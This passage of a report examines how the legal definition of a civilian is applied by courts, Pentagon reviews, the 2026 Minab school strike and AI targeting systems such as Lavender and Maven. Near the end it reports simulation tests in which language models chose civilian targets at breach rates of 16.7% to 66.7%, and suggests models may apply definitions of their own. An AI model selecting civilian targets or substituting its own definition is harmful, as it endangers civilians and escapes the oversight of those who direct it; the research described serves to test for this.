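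A partial reversal is possible. In April 2026 the under secretary, Elbridge Colby, proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35% of its former strength, and the commanders endorsed the idea. By late 2026 there was no public sign that Hegseth had approved it.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, planners relied on outdated intelligence, worked under heavy time pressure and depended too much on artificial intelligence. The civilian-protection staff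 never reviewed the site.

The school had operated openly for more than a decade, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*, so a reviewer whose job was to look for civilians would have had a good chance of finding it. Nobody can prove that a full staff would have caught the mistake, though, because American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

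Internal review after the strike has been no more effective. By September the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had not released it, and the remaining staff of the Civilian Protection Center were not allowed to investigate the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress in May that he knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation in a campaign that had used 13,629 munitions. He also said the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, which the abandoned database could have helped it do.

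Southern Command paused its boat strikes in late June 2026, partly to review its own procedures and partly to help Venezuela after an earthquake. It resumed them in August with new guidance on identifying vessels, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade*, but would not disclose what it had found or changed. Better identification of boats does not settle whether the people on board are lawful targets. Congress could have forced a wider debate, but the House voted 211 to 204 to keep articles of impeachment against Hegseth off the floor.

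### On capture

Under Article 5 of the Third Geneva Convention, a captive who has committed a hostile act and whose status is in doubt must receive a prisoner of war's protection until a "competent tribunal" has decided. Article 45 of Additional Protocol I makes this protection easier to obtain, because it applies if the captive claims prisoner of war status, appears to be entitled to it, or has it claimed for him by his own side. If his captors want to try him for fighting, he also has the right to have a judicial tribunal decide his status, if possible before the trial.

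The captor supplies the tribunal in both cases. Under US Army rules, three officers hear the captive and decide on the balance of the evidence. Such a tribunal can still correct mistakes. In the Gulf War of 1991, American forces held 1,196 hearings for captives whose status was unclear. The tribunals found that 310 were prisoners of war and the other 886, or 74%, were displaced civilians. These were only the doubtful cases among tens of thousands of prisoners, but they show how often soldiers guess wrong when they are unsure.

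After invading Afghanistan in 2001, the United States did not hold individual hearings to determine the status of the men it sent to Guantánamo Bay. President Bush decided in February 2002 that no Taliban fighter qualified as a prisoner of war, and his administration called the detainees "enemy combatants". Without a hearing, a man arrested by mistake could be held for years.

### American judges and the "enemy combatant"

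Afghan allies of the United States captured Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen, in 2001. The government justified holding him with a short statement by a Pentagon official who had no first-hand knowledge of the capture. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Supreme Court ruled that a citizen must be told why the government has classified him as an enemy combatant and have a fair chance to rebut those reasons before a neutral decision-maker. But the leading opinion accepted that Congress had authorised the detention of people who fought for the Taliban, and it allowed a presumption in favour of the government's evidence.

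Nine days later the Pentagon created Combatant Status Review Tribunals for Guantánamo. They applied the Pentagon's own definition, which covered anyone who was "part of or supporting" the Taliban, al-Qaeda or associated forces. At a hearing that December, Judge Joyce Hens Green asked whether the government could detain a little old lady in Switzerland who gave money to what she thought was an orphanage but was really a front for al-Qaeda. The government's lawyer said that it could.

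The tribunals reviewed 558 detainees and cleared 38, or about 7%. The Gulf War tribunals examined a different group of captives, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Still, it is very hard for a detainee to win when the definition includes unwitting donors and the tribunal presumes that the government's evidence is accurate.

In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Supreme Court held that detainees at Guantánamo could challenge their detention before an ordinary federal judge, but it did not say whom the government could detain. Lakhdar Boumediene's case went back to Judge Richard Leon, who adopted the Pentagon's definition, reasoning that judges should not write their own. He rejected the government's decision to hold Boumediene and four other men because its evidence, from a single unnamed informant, did not show that they met the definition. He ordered their release after nearly seven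 years in American custody.

The appeals court in Washington was more generous to the government in *Al-Bihani v. Obama* (2010). Ghaleb Al-Bihani, a Yemeni, had cooked for an Arab unit that fought beside the Taliban. He had carried a rifle but said he never fired it. The court upheld his detention because he had been part of the unit or had materially supported it. Two of the three judges added that the international law of war did not limit the president's power to detain, although the Obama administration had accepted that it did. Seven judges of the court later described that statement as unnecessary to the result.

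Al-Bihani's case concerned detention, and the court did not decide whether American troops could have shot him while he was cooking. In 2010 the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and al-Qaeda preacher in Yemen, asked a federal court to stop the government from killing his son. The judge dismissed the case, partly because he thought such decisions belonged to the president and Congress. An American drone killed al-Awlaki in September 2011. American courts thus gave people more protection against mistaken imprisonment than against mistaken killing. That difference is hard to defend unless judges are bad at supervising a war.

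### Who benefits from doubt at a criminal trial

Criminal courts treat doubt differently because they review an attack to decide whether somebody committed a crime. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia worked out the difference in two cases from the war in Bosnia.

General Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces that besieged Sarajevo, where snipers and shells killed people fetching water or riding trams. In its 2003 judgment, the trial chamber applied its test of reasonable belief to the evidence at trial as well as to conduct in the field. The prosecution had to show that a reasonable person in the attacker's position could not have believed the victim was a combatant. The judges considered the victim's clothing, activity, age and sex, and the distance from which the sniper had fired.

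Tihomir Blaškić was a Bosnian Croat commander tried for crimes against Muslim civilians. In *Blaškić*, the tribunal's appeals chamber ruled in July 2004 that the doubt rule in Article 50 governs soldiers' conduct in the field, and that the prosecution cannot rely on it at trial and must prove that the victim was a civilian.

The two rulings are compatible because a mistake harms different people in the field and at trial. A soldier deciding whether to shoot gives the benefit of the doubt to the potential target, since a mistake may kill a civilian, while a court gives it to the accused soldier, since a mistake may imprison an innocent person.

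Suppose all the evidence makes it 70% likely that a dead man was a farmer and 30% likely that he was a fighter. The table shows how different reviewers would probably treat him. The Pentagon's standard comes from its assessment of three strikes in Yemen, as quoted by Al-Monitor (2026).

| Who decides | Standard | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier with the same evidence before the attack | Reasonable belief that he is a fighter | No attack |
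| Pentagon casualty review | "More likely than not" | Civilian |
| UN mission in Afghanistan | "Clear and convincing" evidence | Left out of the count |
| Criminal court | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Not proven to be a civilian |

A government that cites an acquittal as proof that the victim was a fighter, or even that the attack was lawful, is therefore misusing it.

In *Blaškić*, the appeals chamber also corrected the tribunal's definition of a civilian. The trial judges had looked at what a victim was doing when he died, but the appeals chamber ruled that a member of an armed organisation does not become a civilian because he is unarmed or away from the fighting. In *Galić*, the judges had noted that one man at the scene of a shooting was an off-duty soldier without a uniform or weapon. Those facts affect what a sniper could reasonably have believed about him, but under *Blaškić* they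 do not make him a civilian.

The tribunal's judges did not always follow the correction. In January 2005, a trial chamber counted soldiers who had laid down their arms among the civilian population, according to extracts collected by the Case Matrix Network, a service for war crimes lawyers. The chamber cited the *Blaškić* trial judgment, which the appeals chamber had corrected six months earlier. The error did not affect the result, because the case concerned the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, which had at least 7,000 residents and no military objectives. The tribunal followed Article 50 in its 2016 judgment of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić.

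### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try individuals for intentionally attacking civilians in international or non-international armed conflicts. The prosecution has to prove intent, so an attacker who believed his victims were fighters may be acquitted even if that belief was unreasonable. This test is harder to meet than the one in *Galić*, where it was enough that the attacker should have known the victims were civilians.

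A commander who mistakes a farmer for a fighter has made a mistake of fact and does not intend to attack a civilian. A commander who knows that his target is a court clerk, but thinks clerks are lawful targets, has made a mistake of law. Under Article 32 of the International Criminal Court's statute, a mistake of law is a defence only if it removes the intent the crime requires. His lawyer could argue that he never intended to attack anyone he regarded as a civilian. The better view is that he need only know the facts that make the clerk a civilian. Otherwise a warring party could give its fighters immunity by redefining civilians as lawful targets.

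The ICC's judges took a similar approach in 2011, in the case of Callixte Mbarushimana, an official of a Rwandan rebel group in eastern Congo. Witnesses said that the rebels regarded Congolese civilians and soldiers as "all the same" and had orders to kill everything that moved. The judges treated this as evidence that the fighters meant to attack civilians. They also held that an attack on civilians can be a crime even if it is also aimed at soldiers in the same village. But they did not send Mbarushimana to trial, because the evidence did not show that he had contributed enough to the crimes.

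In October 2025 the court convicted Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a leader of the Janjaweed militia in Sudan, of 27 counts of war crimes and crimes against humanity. The militia fought beside government forces in Darfur in 2003 and 2004 and treated Fur villagers as rebels or rebel supporters. His crimes included attacking civilians and persecuting Fur men whom the attackers associated with the rebels. The court sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

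That judgment came 21 years after the crimes. Sudan had not joined the ICC, so the judges could act only because the UN Security Council referred Darfur to them in 2005. They issued a warrant for Abd-Al-Rahman in 2007, and he surrendered in 2020. Iran has not joined the court either, and the Security Council is very unlikely to refer the Minab strike because the United States can veto a referral. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction, but that would also expose its own forces to prosecution.

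### UN inquiries and casualty recorders

UN inquiries and private casualty recorders can investigate without an attacker's consent and publish while a war is still going on. In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to regard the strike on a school in Minab as a war crime. It concluded that the school had been "the intended point of impact", not collateral damage. Admiral Cooper had told Congress that the school was on an active missile base. A nearby base might explain the mistake, but did not make the school a military objective. The mission could not compel the Pentagon to hand over its own investigation or accept the mission's findings.

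Article 90 of Additional Protocol I provides for a more formal body, the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission. It can investigate only if the states concerned accept its competence, and its findings and recommendations do not bind them. The Commission was formed in 1991 and carried out its first investigation in 2017, into an explosion that killed a paramedic in eastern Ukraine. Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019.

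Casualty recorders such as the British group Airwars have no official standing, but they can get an attacker to re-examine its strikes. The Pentagon acknowledged that three strikes in Yemen in April 2025 had killed 153 civilians. Human Rights Watch attributes 80 of those deaths to an attack on a port and 68 to an attack on a migrant detention centre. The Costs of War Project at Brown University has a higher count of 208, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). As of February 2026, the Pentagon was assessing 15 more incidents in Yemen because of reports received through private organisations.

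This works only if somebody receives the report. After the American attack on Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to Southern Command, but the command had no procedure for accepting it. The Pentagon told the group to send the evidence to the Civilian Protection Center, which had nine people left.

An attacker can also keep a disputed group out of its review. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the count for 2025 omits everyone the Pentagon killed on the alleged drug boats. Casualty recorders can call those people civilians, but the Pentagon's assessors will not reconsider individual cases if the department has already excluded the whole group.

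Outside pressure can eventually change a government's practice. In 2015 Dutch aircraft bombed a car-bomb factory in Iraq, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. The public did not learn that the Netherlands was responsible until 2019, and the scandal led to reforms. Airwars' *New analysis reveals extent of US erosion of civilian protection commitments* found major improvements in Dutch policy and practice. In 2023 the Netherlands and the United States founded an international group to share methods of preventing civilian harm. The group met at NATO headquarters in September 2026 under British and Dutch leadership, and ProPublica reported that no American delegation would attend.

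### Rulings while the fighting continues

National courts can rule during a war, as the Israeli Supreme Court did on targeted killings in 2006, but their orders bind only their own side. The International Court of Justice can give urgent orders to states if they have accepted its jurisdiction over the dispute. In March 2022 it ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, but Russia continued them. Armed groups cannot be parties to the court's cases, so it could not bind both Israel and Hamas.

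The ICC comes closest to a court for both sides, because it tries individuals and can prosecute rebels as well as generals. In November 2024, during the war in Gaza, it issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, its former defence minister and the commander of Hamas's military wing. Israel rejected the court's jurisdiction and did not hand over either man, and the Hamas commander was already dead. Even if the court had tried all three at once, its judges would have ruled on particular past attacks, and each army would still have decided for itself whom to attack next.

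## How does a definition of "civilian" get into a targeting machine?

Armies now use targeting machines to help decide whom to attack. A targeting machine is software that marks, ranks or selects people or objects for attack, whether or not a human approves the result. It cannot detect civilians directly, because no sensor can record a person's legal status. A camera can record a man's face and a phone mast can register his call, but whether he is a civilian may depend on whether an armed group has given him a lasting combat role, or whether his army has released him from service.

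Facial recognition has the same limit. It can match a face at a checkpoint to a name in a database, but it cannot establish whether that person is a civilian or a fighter who is out of action, as Leiden University researcher Emelie Andersin points out in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*.

Developers give the machine indirect evidence of whether someone is a civilian, such as phone contacts or past addresses. A definition of "civilian" enters the system at five points: the written requirement, the labels on the training examples, the features used as evidence, the score threshold and the instructions to the human reviewer. People make a choice at each point, and any of these choices can change who is on the target list even if the army's legal manual stays the same.

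### What is known about Lavender

Lavender, which the Israeli army has used in Gaza, is the best-known example. Six Israeli intelligence officers described it to the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). They said it scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Four of them said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, mostly junior. About two weeks into the war, the army reportedly began asking officers to treat Lavender's results almost as orders.

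The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024, last updated 19 October 2026) describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that cross-references existing intelligence. The IDF says an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and a commander decides whether to strike. It also says nobody may be treated as a target solely because he is in the database. In its reply to The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), the IDF also denied using any artificial intelligence that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

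That last denial is hard to believe. In a lecture in February 2023, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described software "for finding new terrorists" that the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. The software rated people by how closely they resembled known militants, and he said his unit ranked the results and set the threshold. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes the software was Lavender or another tool based on the same technology.

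The word "database" may still be accurate. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) suggests that people first specify the attributes of a Hamas member, and software then fills a layer of the database with everyone who matches. If so, software would have entered the names that an analyst sees there.

A military spokesman said that Lavender was "not a list of operatives eligible for attack". SpaceWar questions the distinction between a list of presumed members and a list of potential targets, because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, which in effect makes them the same. The distinction makes sense if an analyst has to investigate each name before an attack. The dispute is mostly about how much checking took place, and the officers and the military contradict each other on this.

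No outsider can settle it yet. *The Guardian*'s report drew on testimony from the same six officers, so it does not independently confirm their account. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) still traces most public knowledge of Lavender to journalists' interviews with Israeli analysts, and IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean research institute in Barcelona, notes that the army has not let outsiders examine its systems. It is also unknown how many people died because of a score. The officers also disagree about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean it ended around the time the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists.

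The officers' account of how the machine worked is more credible than their figures, because the Unit 8200 lecture supports it and the lecturer had no reason to make the system look bad.

### The written requirement

The IDF's procedure allows intelligence officers to designate a person as a target for being a member of an organised armed group, "like Hamas's military wing", or for taking a direct part in hostilities. Both grounds have a basis in law. But the military's public summary does not define membership, and the ICRC and the US Department of Defense would disagree about whether the wing's cooks are members. Lawyers can leave that question open in a document, but the people who build the machine have to decide whether to include cooks in the examples of members they give it.

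A requirement also specifies which lawful targets the army wants to find. According to +972 Magazine, before October 2023 the Israeli army used "human target" to mean a senior commander whom it was prepared to kill at home, and officers investigated each one at length. After the 7 October attack, the army extended the term to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank.

This decision lengthened the list from a few dozen people to tens of thousands. It did not turn any civilian into a fighter, since a junior member of the wing is as much a member as his commander. But officers could not investigate so many people individually, and a senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war. The army therefore used a machine to identify them, though it knew less about them than about their commanders.

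### The labels

In machine learning, a label is the category that people attach to an example in the training data. The usual method is supervised learning. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) explains that in this method every example comes with the correct answer. Developers might give the machine the records of 5,000 people, each labelled "member" or "not a member", and the machine would look for patterns that separate the two groups.

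Andersin describes Lavender as a supervised system. Human Rights Watch thinks it probably used a variant called positive unlabeled learning, in which known members are labeled and everyone else is unlabeled. A system trained this way has no confirmed examples of civilians. It compares the known members with a general population that includes both civilians and undiscovered members.

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I also defines civilians by exclusion, but it excludes only people who belong to a category in the treaty. Under positive unlabeled learning, a person can drop out of the civilian category by resembling people labeled as non-civilians.

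The choice of labelled people therefore matters. A source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. He said the training data included civil defence workers, such as firefighters and rescuers, and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. It is not known how many of these people the data included.

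Even a few hundred such labels could endanger people who were never labelled. If some rescue workers who phone hospitals at night, travel towards explosions and keep in touch with the police are labelled "Hamas operative", the machine may treat these habits as signs of membership. It would then give high scores to ambulance drivers and volunteers with the same habits who were never in the training data. The source made the same point, saying that the labels exposed many people with "a civilian communication profile".

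Ordinary testing would not reveal the mistake. Developers commonly split their data at random, train the machine on one part and test it on the other, so the wrong labels end up in both parts. If somebody has labelled a rescue worker an operative and the machine does the same, its answer is scored as correct. The test measures how well the machine's output matches the labels, so the result could be perfect even if the labels were contrary to law.

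*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* argues that regulators should control the classification algorithm itself rather than the weapon system's outcomes. Early inspection is a good idea, because outcomes in war are slow and difficult to count. But the code would look the same whether or not the labels in the training data were sound, so an inspector would also need that data and the labellers' instructions.

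Those instructions may come from another branch of the law. Human Rights Watch points out that Israel's military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups and has detained people merely for belonging to banned organisations. Human Rights Watch does not claim that Lavender's developers used these bans. If they did, the machine would have been trained to flag people whom an army may perhaps prosecute under its own orders but may not attack.

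### The features

The machine calculates a person's score from facts about them, called features. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, later identified as the commander of Unit 8200, gives examples for a "target machine" much like Lavender. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often can raise the score. Sariel writes that people choose the features at first, but that the machine later finds others itself.

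Most of these features show whom a person knows, which is poor evidence of what he does. The cook in an armed wing is in the same chat groups as the fighters, lives near them and phones them about meals. Under the ICRC's test he is a civilian, but a machine that works only from contacts and addresses can't apply that test, so it will probably mark him even if the army's lawyers have adopted it. The choice of data can override the written definition without anyone intending it to.

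The officers told +972 Magazine that Lavender sometimes marked police, civil defence workers and relatives of militants because their communications resembled those of known members. It also marked people who had the same name and nickname as a member, or a phone that had once belonged to one. B. said most mistakes occurred when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and the army then bombed that person at home.

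A feature can also become less informative as conditions change. Someone who kept changing his address in Gaza in 2022 may have been hiding. In October 2023, Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, and after that a new address was hardly evidence of hiding. A machine trained on pre-war data that still used this feature would have raised the scores of people who obeyed the evacuation order.

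Other software processes some of the evidence before it reaches a targeting system. Fortune (2025) published an Associated Press investigation in which an Israeli intelligence officer said that the army used Microsoft's cloud service to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. Analysts could then cross-check the text with the army's targeting systems. The Associated Press also reported that a system had identified secondary-school pupils as potential fighters. The only evidence against them was a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which listed at least 1,000 exam candidates.

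A machine can affect civilians without classifying anybody. Israel divided Gaza into 620 blocks and used mobile phone signals to estimate how many residents had left each one. Human Rights Watch warned that an officer might conclude that a block was nearly empty when its residents were still there but could not charge their phones, because Gaza had very little electricity. In June 2025 +972 Magazine reported that the army was using an algorithm it knew to be inaccurate to declare neighbourhoods clear, and that strikes on those neighbourhoods had killed hundreds of civilians. An inaccurate count distorts the proportionality assessment, because an attacker does not weigh the lives of people it thinks have left.

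### The score threshold

Somebody has to decide how high a score makes a person a target. Human Rights Watch and +972 Magazine both report that Israeli officers set this threshold. B. said that on days when no one's score was high enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because commanders kept demanding more targets.

In principle, the definition of a civilian determines who is a lawful target, and the threshold is a separate choice about how sure the army must be before it treats someone as a lawful target. IEMed observes that a low threshold could make a whole campaign effectively indiscriminate, even with a very reliable system.

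The officers' accounts mix up the definition of an operative with the level of certainty needed to mark someone as one. One officer told the Guardian that the number of people marked depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the army defined the term more broadly, he said, the machine began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. Lowering the bar apparently added a different kind of person, whose job may not have been in doubt, whereas lowering the threshold on a score that measured only certainty would have added people who were less clearly fighters.

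The likely explanation is that the score measured how closely a man resembled the labelled members. A policeman may have scored highly because he shared many features with them. A score of 70 did not necessarily mean a 70% chance of being a militant, unless the developers had checked that about 70 in every 100 people with that score were militants. An officer who lowered the threshold could therefore widen the definition of a militant while believing that he was only accepting a little more risk.

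### The reviewer's check

A human reviewer could correct all of this by applying the legal definition to the evidence. The IDF's rules require an independent examination by an analyst, and an intelligence official described a similar rule to the Washington Post in an investigation that also appeared in the NZ Herald. The IDF told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made a human-led process more accurate.

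Several of the officers, however, told +972 Magazine that before striking a junior target they had to check only that the target was male, on the assumption that the armed wings had no women. They usually did this by listening to his voice. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human". Officers still estimated the harm to bystanders, but they did not check again whether the man was a fighter.

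This check can catch the mistake when a woman has her husband's phone, but not when the target is a male baker, teacher or rescue worker. Andersin rightly concludes that such a superficial check could not satisfy the principle of distinction, even if officers relied on it only occasionally.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the reported haste to fatigue, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much. More time would help only if reviewers also had the right question to answer. Suppose an analyst has two hours to review a Gaza traffic policeman, and her instructions are to confirm that he works for Hamas. She will find his payslips and approve the target. He would be protected only if her instructions required her to find out what he does and whether he belongs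 to the armed wing.

### What "90% accurate" means

The army reportedly approved the wide use of Lavender after officers checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that it had been correct in about 90% of cases. This measure is more useful than the one in the earlier example of the town with 200 fighters because it directly describes the people on the list, but it still depends on what the officers counted as correct.

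Suppose a machine marks 1,000 people. Investigators later establish that 180 are fighters, 240 are members of the armed wing who only support the fighters, 400 are police or government officials, and 180 have no link to the group.

| People who count as targets | Correctly marked | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 180 | 18% | 82% |
| Everyone in the armed wing | 420 | 42% | 58% |
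| Everyone in the armed wing, plus police and officials | 820 | 82% | 18% |

The machine and the 1,000 people are the same in every row. Its accuracy is 18% under the ICRC's test and could be 42% under the American test if the group has fully integrated its support members. None of the main legal readings supports the 82% figure, because officials and police are normally civilians, but a general who heard "82% accurate" would probably think the machine was good.

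The definition also affects whether anyone sees a reason to improve the machine. Suppose the army raises the threshold, and the machine now marks only 400 people: 150 fighters, 120 support members, 90 police and officials, and 40 others. Under the narrowest definition, accuracy rises from 18% to 37.5%. Under the broadest, it rises only from 82% to 90%, and the army loses more than half of the people it regards as targets. An officer who uses the broad definition would see little benefit in the change, even though it removes 570 people who are not fighters from the list.

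Checking that targets are male would achieve much less. If 50 of the original 1,000 were women, none of them fighters, removing them would raise accuracy under the narrowest definition from 18% to 19%.

+972 Magazine describes Lavender's 90% accuracy figure in two ways. In one passage, it is how accurately the system identified an "affiliation with Hamas". In another, the remaining 10% are people who did not belong to Hamas's military wing. A ministry clerk could be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing.

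The published totals suggest that the looser meaning is closer to the truth. If 90% of the 37,000 people marked belonged to an armed wing, that makes 33,300 members. The Guardian reports that American and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for the difference, or the estimates could have been too low. But Lavender would then have had to find nearly every member of both groups, including the junior ones whom Israel had not tracked.

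Even on the army's own test, an error rate of 10% at the peak of 37,000 would mean 3,700 people marked by mistake. These figures are rough, and the sample and the peak may come from different thresholds.

### Old classifications and the school in Minab

A machine can also apply a good definition to outdated facts. In February 2026, American missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran. Because the target was a building, planners had to decide whether it was a civilian object. A working primary school clearly is one, but the US military's records still classified the site as an Iranian military facility.

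Satellite images showed walls between the school and the military compound by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings in 2018, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. An American analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main database for developing targets. Analysts reviewed the building again in later years but didn't correct that database.

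The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* traces the failure partly to the database's age. The military built it in the 1980s, and people still enter much of the data by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, although in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, had described long-standing deficiencies. An optional procedure exists for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it for the school.

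The role of AI is less certain than the headlines suggest. American planners were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps prioritise targets. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that published reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack a school. There is also no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

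The more plausible criticism is that people trusted the software to do something it did not do. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* cites officials familiar with the Pentagon's unpublished investigation, who reportedly said that staff at Central Command apparently expected Maven to notice old or inconsistent intelligence. To judge how far AI contributed, outsiders would need to know whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only displayed one that planners had already listed, and what the person who approved it saw. A planner using a paper file could have made the same mistake from the same record, but probably could not have handled as many targets in a day.

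Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Palantir has developed tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target. These changes make sense for buildings because software can compare a target list with public maps and flag any school for human review.

Out-of-date records of people are harder to correct, because no public map shows who has left an armed group. Suppose an army has an accurate list of 1,000 fighters, and a tenth of those remaining give up fighting each year. After seven years, the age of the imagery reportedly behind the Minab strike, 478 would still be fighters. The other 522 would be civilians again under the ICRC's guidance, but the list would still name them as fighters.

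One Israeli officer told +972 Magazine that the army could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform "in the past year or two". Under that rule, the army could still have bombed someone who had left the group 18 months earlier. If each classification came with a date and a reason, a reviewer could at least see how old the evidence was, and if it also had an expiry date, someone would have to review it again.

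### Tests of language models

Targeting systems have begun to use language models too. The Decoder reports that Maven contained Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Developers can give a language model a definition in ordinary words, which a lawyer can read and correct, without first labelling thousands of people. But the model may not follow the definition, and it may draw on other ideas of a civilian from its training text.

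*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how language models choose targets when they act as military decision-makers in multi-turn simulated conflicts. It measured how often the models chose civilian targets and targets with both civilian and military uses. It also measured how much harm to non-combatants the models accepted, using a simulated casualty value for each target.

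All the models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation, almost four times as many as Google's Gemini-2.5, which chose 0.90. The average simulated casualty value was 28.4 for LLaMA-3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. Both companies have since released newer models, so these rates are out of date, but the size of the gap is still a good reason to test the particular model an army intends to use.

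Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *WARBENCH*, a benchmark for military decision-making, from anonymised scenarios based on historical conflicts, and included simulated violations of humanitarian law. They intend it strictly for research and forbid its use in military operations or tactical planning.

To calculate a rate of attacks on civilian targets, Drinkall first had to decide which targets were civilian. His experiment therefore tests whether a model respects a classification, but not whether it could produce one in a disputed case. A test of that ability could describe an armed group's cook, a police officer and a former fighter, and give the model the ICRC's definition of "civilian" in one run and the Pentagon's in another. The model's answer about the cook should change with the definition, and if it didn't, the model would be applying a definition of its own.

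## Whose definition should the machine apply when definitions conflict?

The developers of a targeting machine have to either give it somebody's definition of a civilian or keep it from classifying people. When an army fights alone, its developers may make this choice without noticing, because they follow the army's manual. When two armies share a machine but read the law differently, they can't avoid the question of whose definition to use.

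### Two armies and three people

At the request of a third government, two hypothetical states, Northland and Southland, are fighting an armed group that holds several towns. Of the two, only Northland has joined Additional Protocol I. They share a machine that ranks people for attack. Northland's manual follows the ICRC's test, under which only people with a lasting combat role belong to the group. Southland's manual follows the Pentagon's test, under which people who do support work under the group's orders can also belong to it.

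The shared files describe three people. A fundraiser collects money for the group from shopkeepers. A cook lives in one of its camps, takes orders from the camp commander and has never trained with a weapon. A police officer patrols the market of a town the group controls, with a rifle on his shoulder.

Article 50 of the Protocol covers only international armed conflicts, so Northland's membership doesn't settle any of these cases. Both armies have the same customary duty not to attack civilians, but they disagree about who counts as a civilian. If they later used the machine in a war against a state that had joined the Protocol, treaty law would bind Northland, but not Southland, to the doubt rule.

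Coalitions had to deal with such differences long before they had targeting software. Each country keeps its own rules of engagement, and a national officer, often called the red card holder, can refuse to let that country's aircraft or bases take part in a strike. But the officer needs enough information to recognize a strike that the country would refuse. A shared machine applies a definition before anyone sees the list, and Northland's officer may see only a name and a high score, with no sign that the person is a cook.

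### The user government's official reading

In the simplest design, each army loads its own definition. A state is responsible under international law for its attacks, and its government may have to answer to voters and courts. Its soldiers have trained with its manual, so a machine that used a different definition would give them two sets of rules.

The design cannot correct a bad reading, however. A machine built to the Taliban's 2012 definition would have listed Afghan officials as targets even when it worked as designed. It can also be unclear which reading is official. The Pentagon's manual does not treat fundraising alone as a ground for attack, yet the US government has relied on a secret legal opinion to kill the crews of alleged drug boats. A developer told to follow "the government's reading" would have to ask whether that means the published manual, the secret opinion or the latest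 order.

In the coalition, the cook would appear on Southland's screen as a target and on Northland's as a civilian. This arrangement works until the armies share intelligence. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state that knowingly helps another commit an unlawful act is also responsible if the act would be unlawful for the helping state too. If the ICRC's reading is right, Southland may not attack the cook, and Northland may not help by supplying her location. Northland would struggle to claim that it didn't know she was a civilian, because its own software would have recorded her as one.

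### The law as the ICRC reads it

A second design gives every user the ICRC's reading, which is public and applies to both sides of a war. The ICRC also has no army. The UN mission in Afghanistan used this reading to count the victims of both the government and the Taliban. Under it, Southland could still attack the group's fighters, but not the support staff whom its own manual lets it attack.

Southland can reasonably object that it never agreed to this and that the ICRC cannot make law. If the developers imposed the ICRC's reading anyway, Southland could ignore the machine's answers, change the software or buy another product, and the cook would be no safer in any of these cases.

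Even if Southland accepted the ICRC's reading, a machine that works from phone records and addresses might still produce a list of the fighters' acquaintances.

### The most protective reading that binds a user

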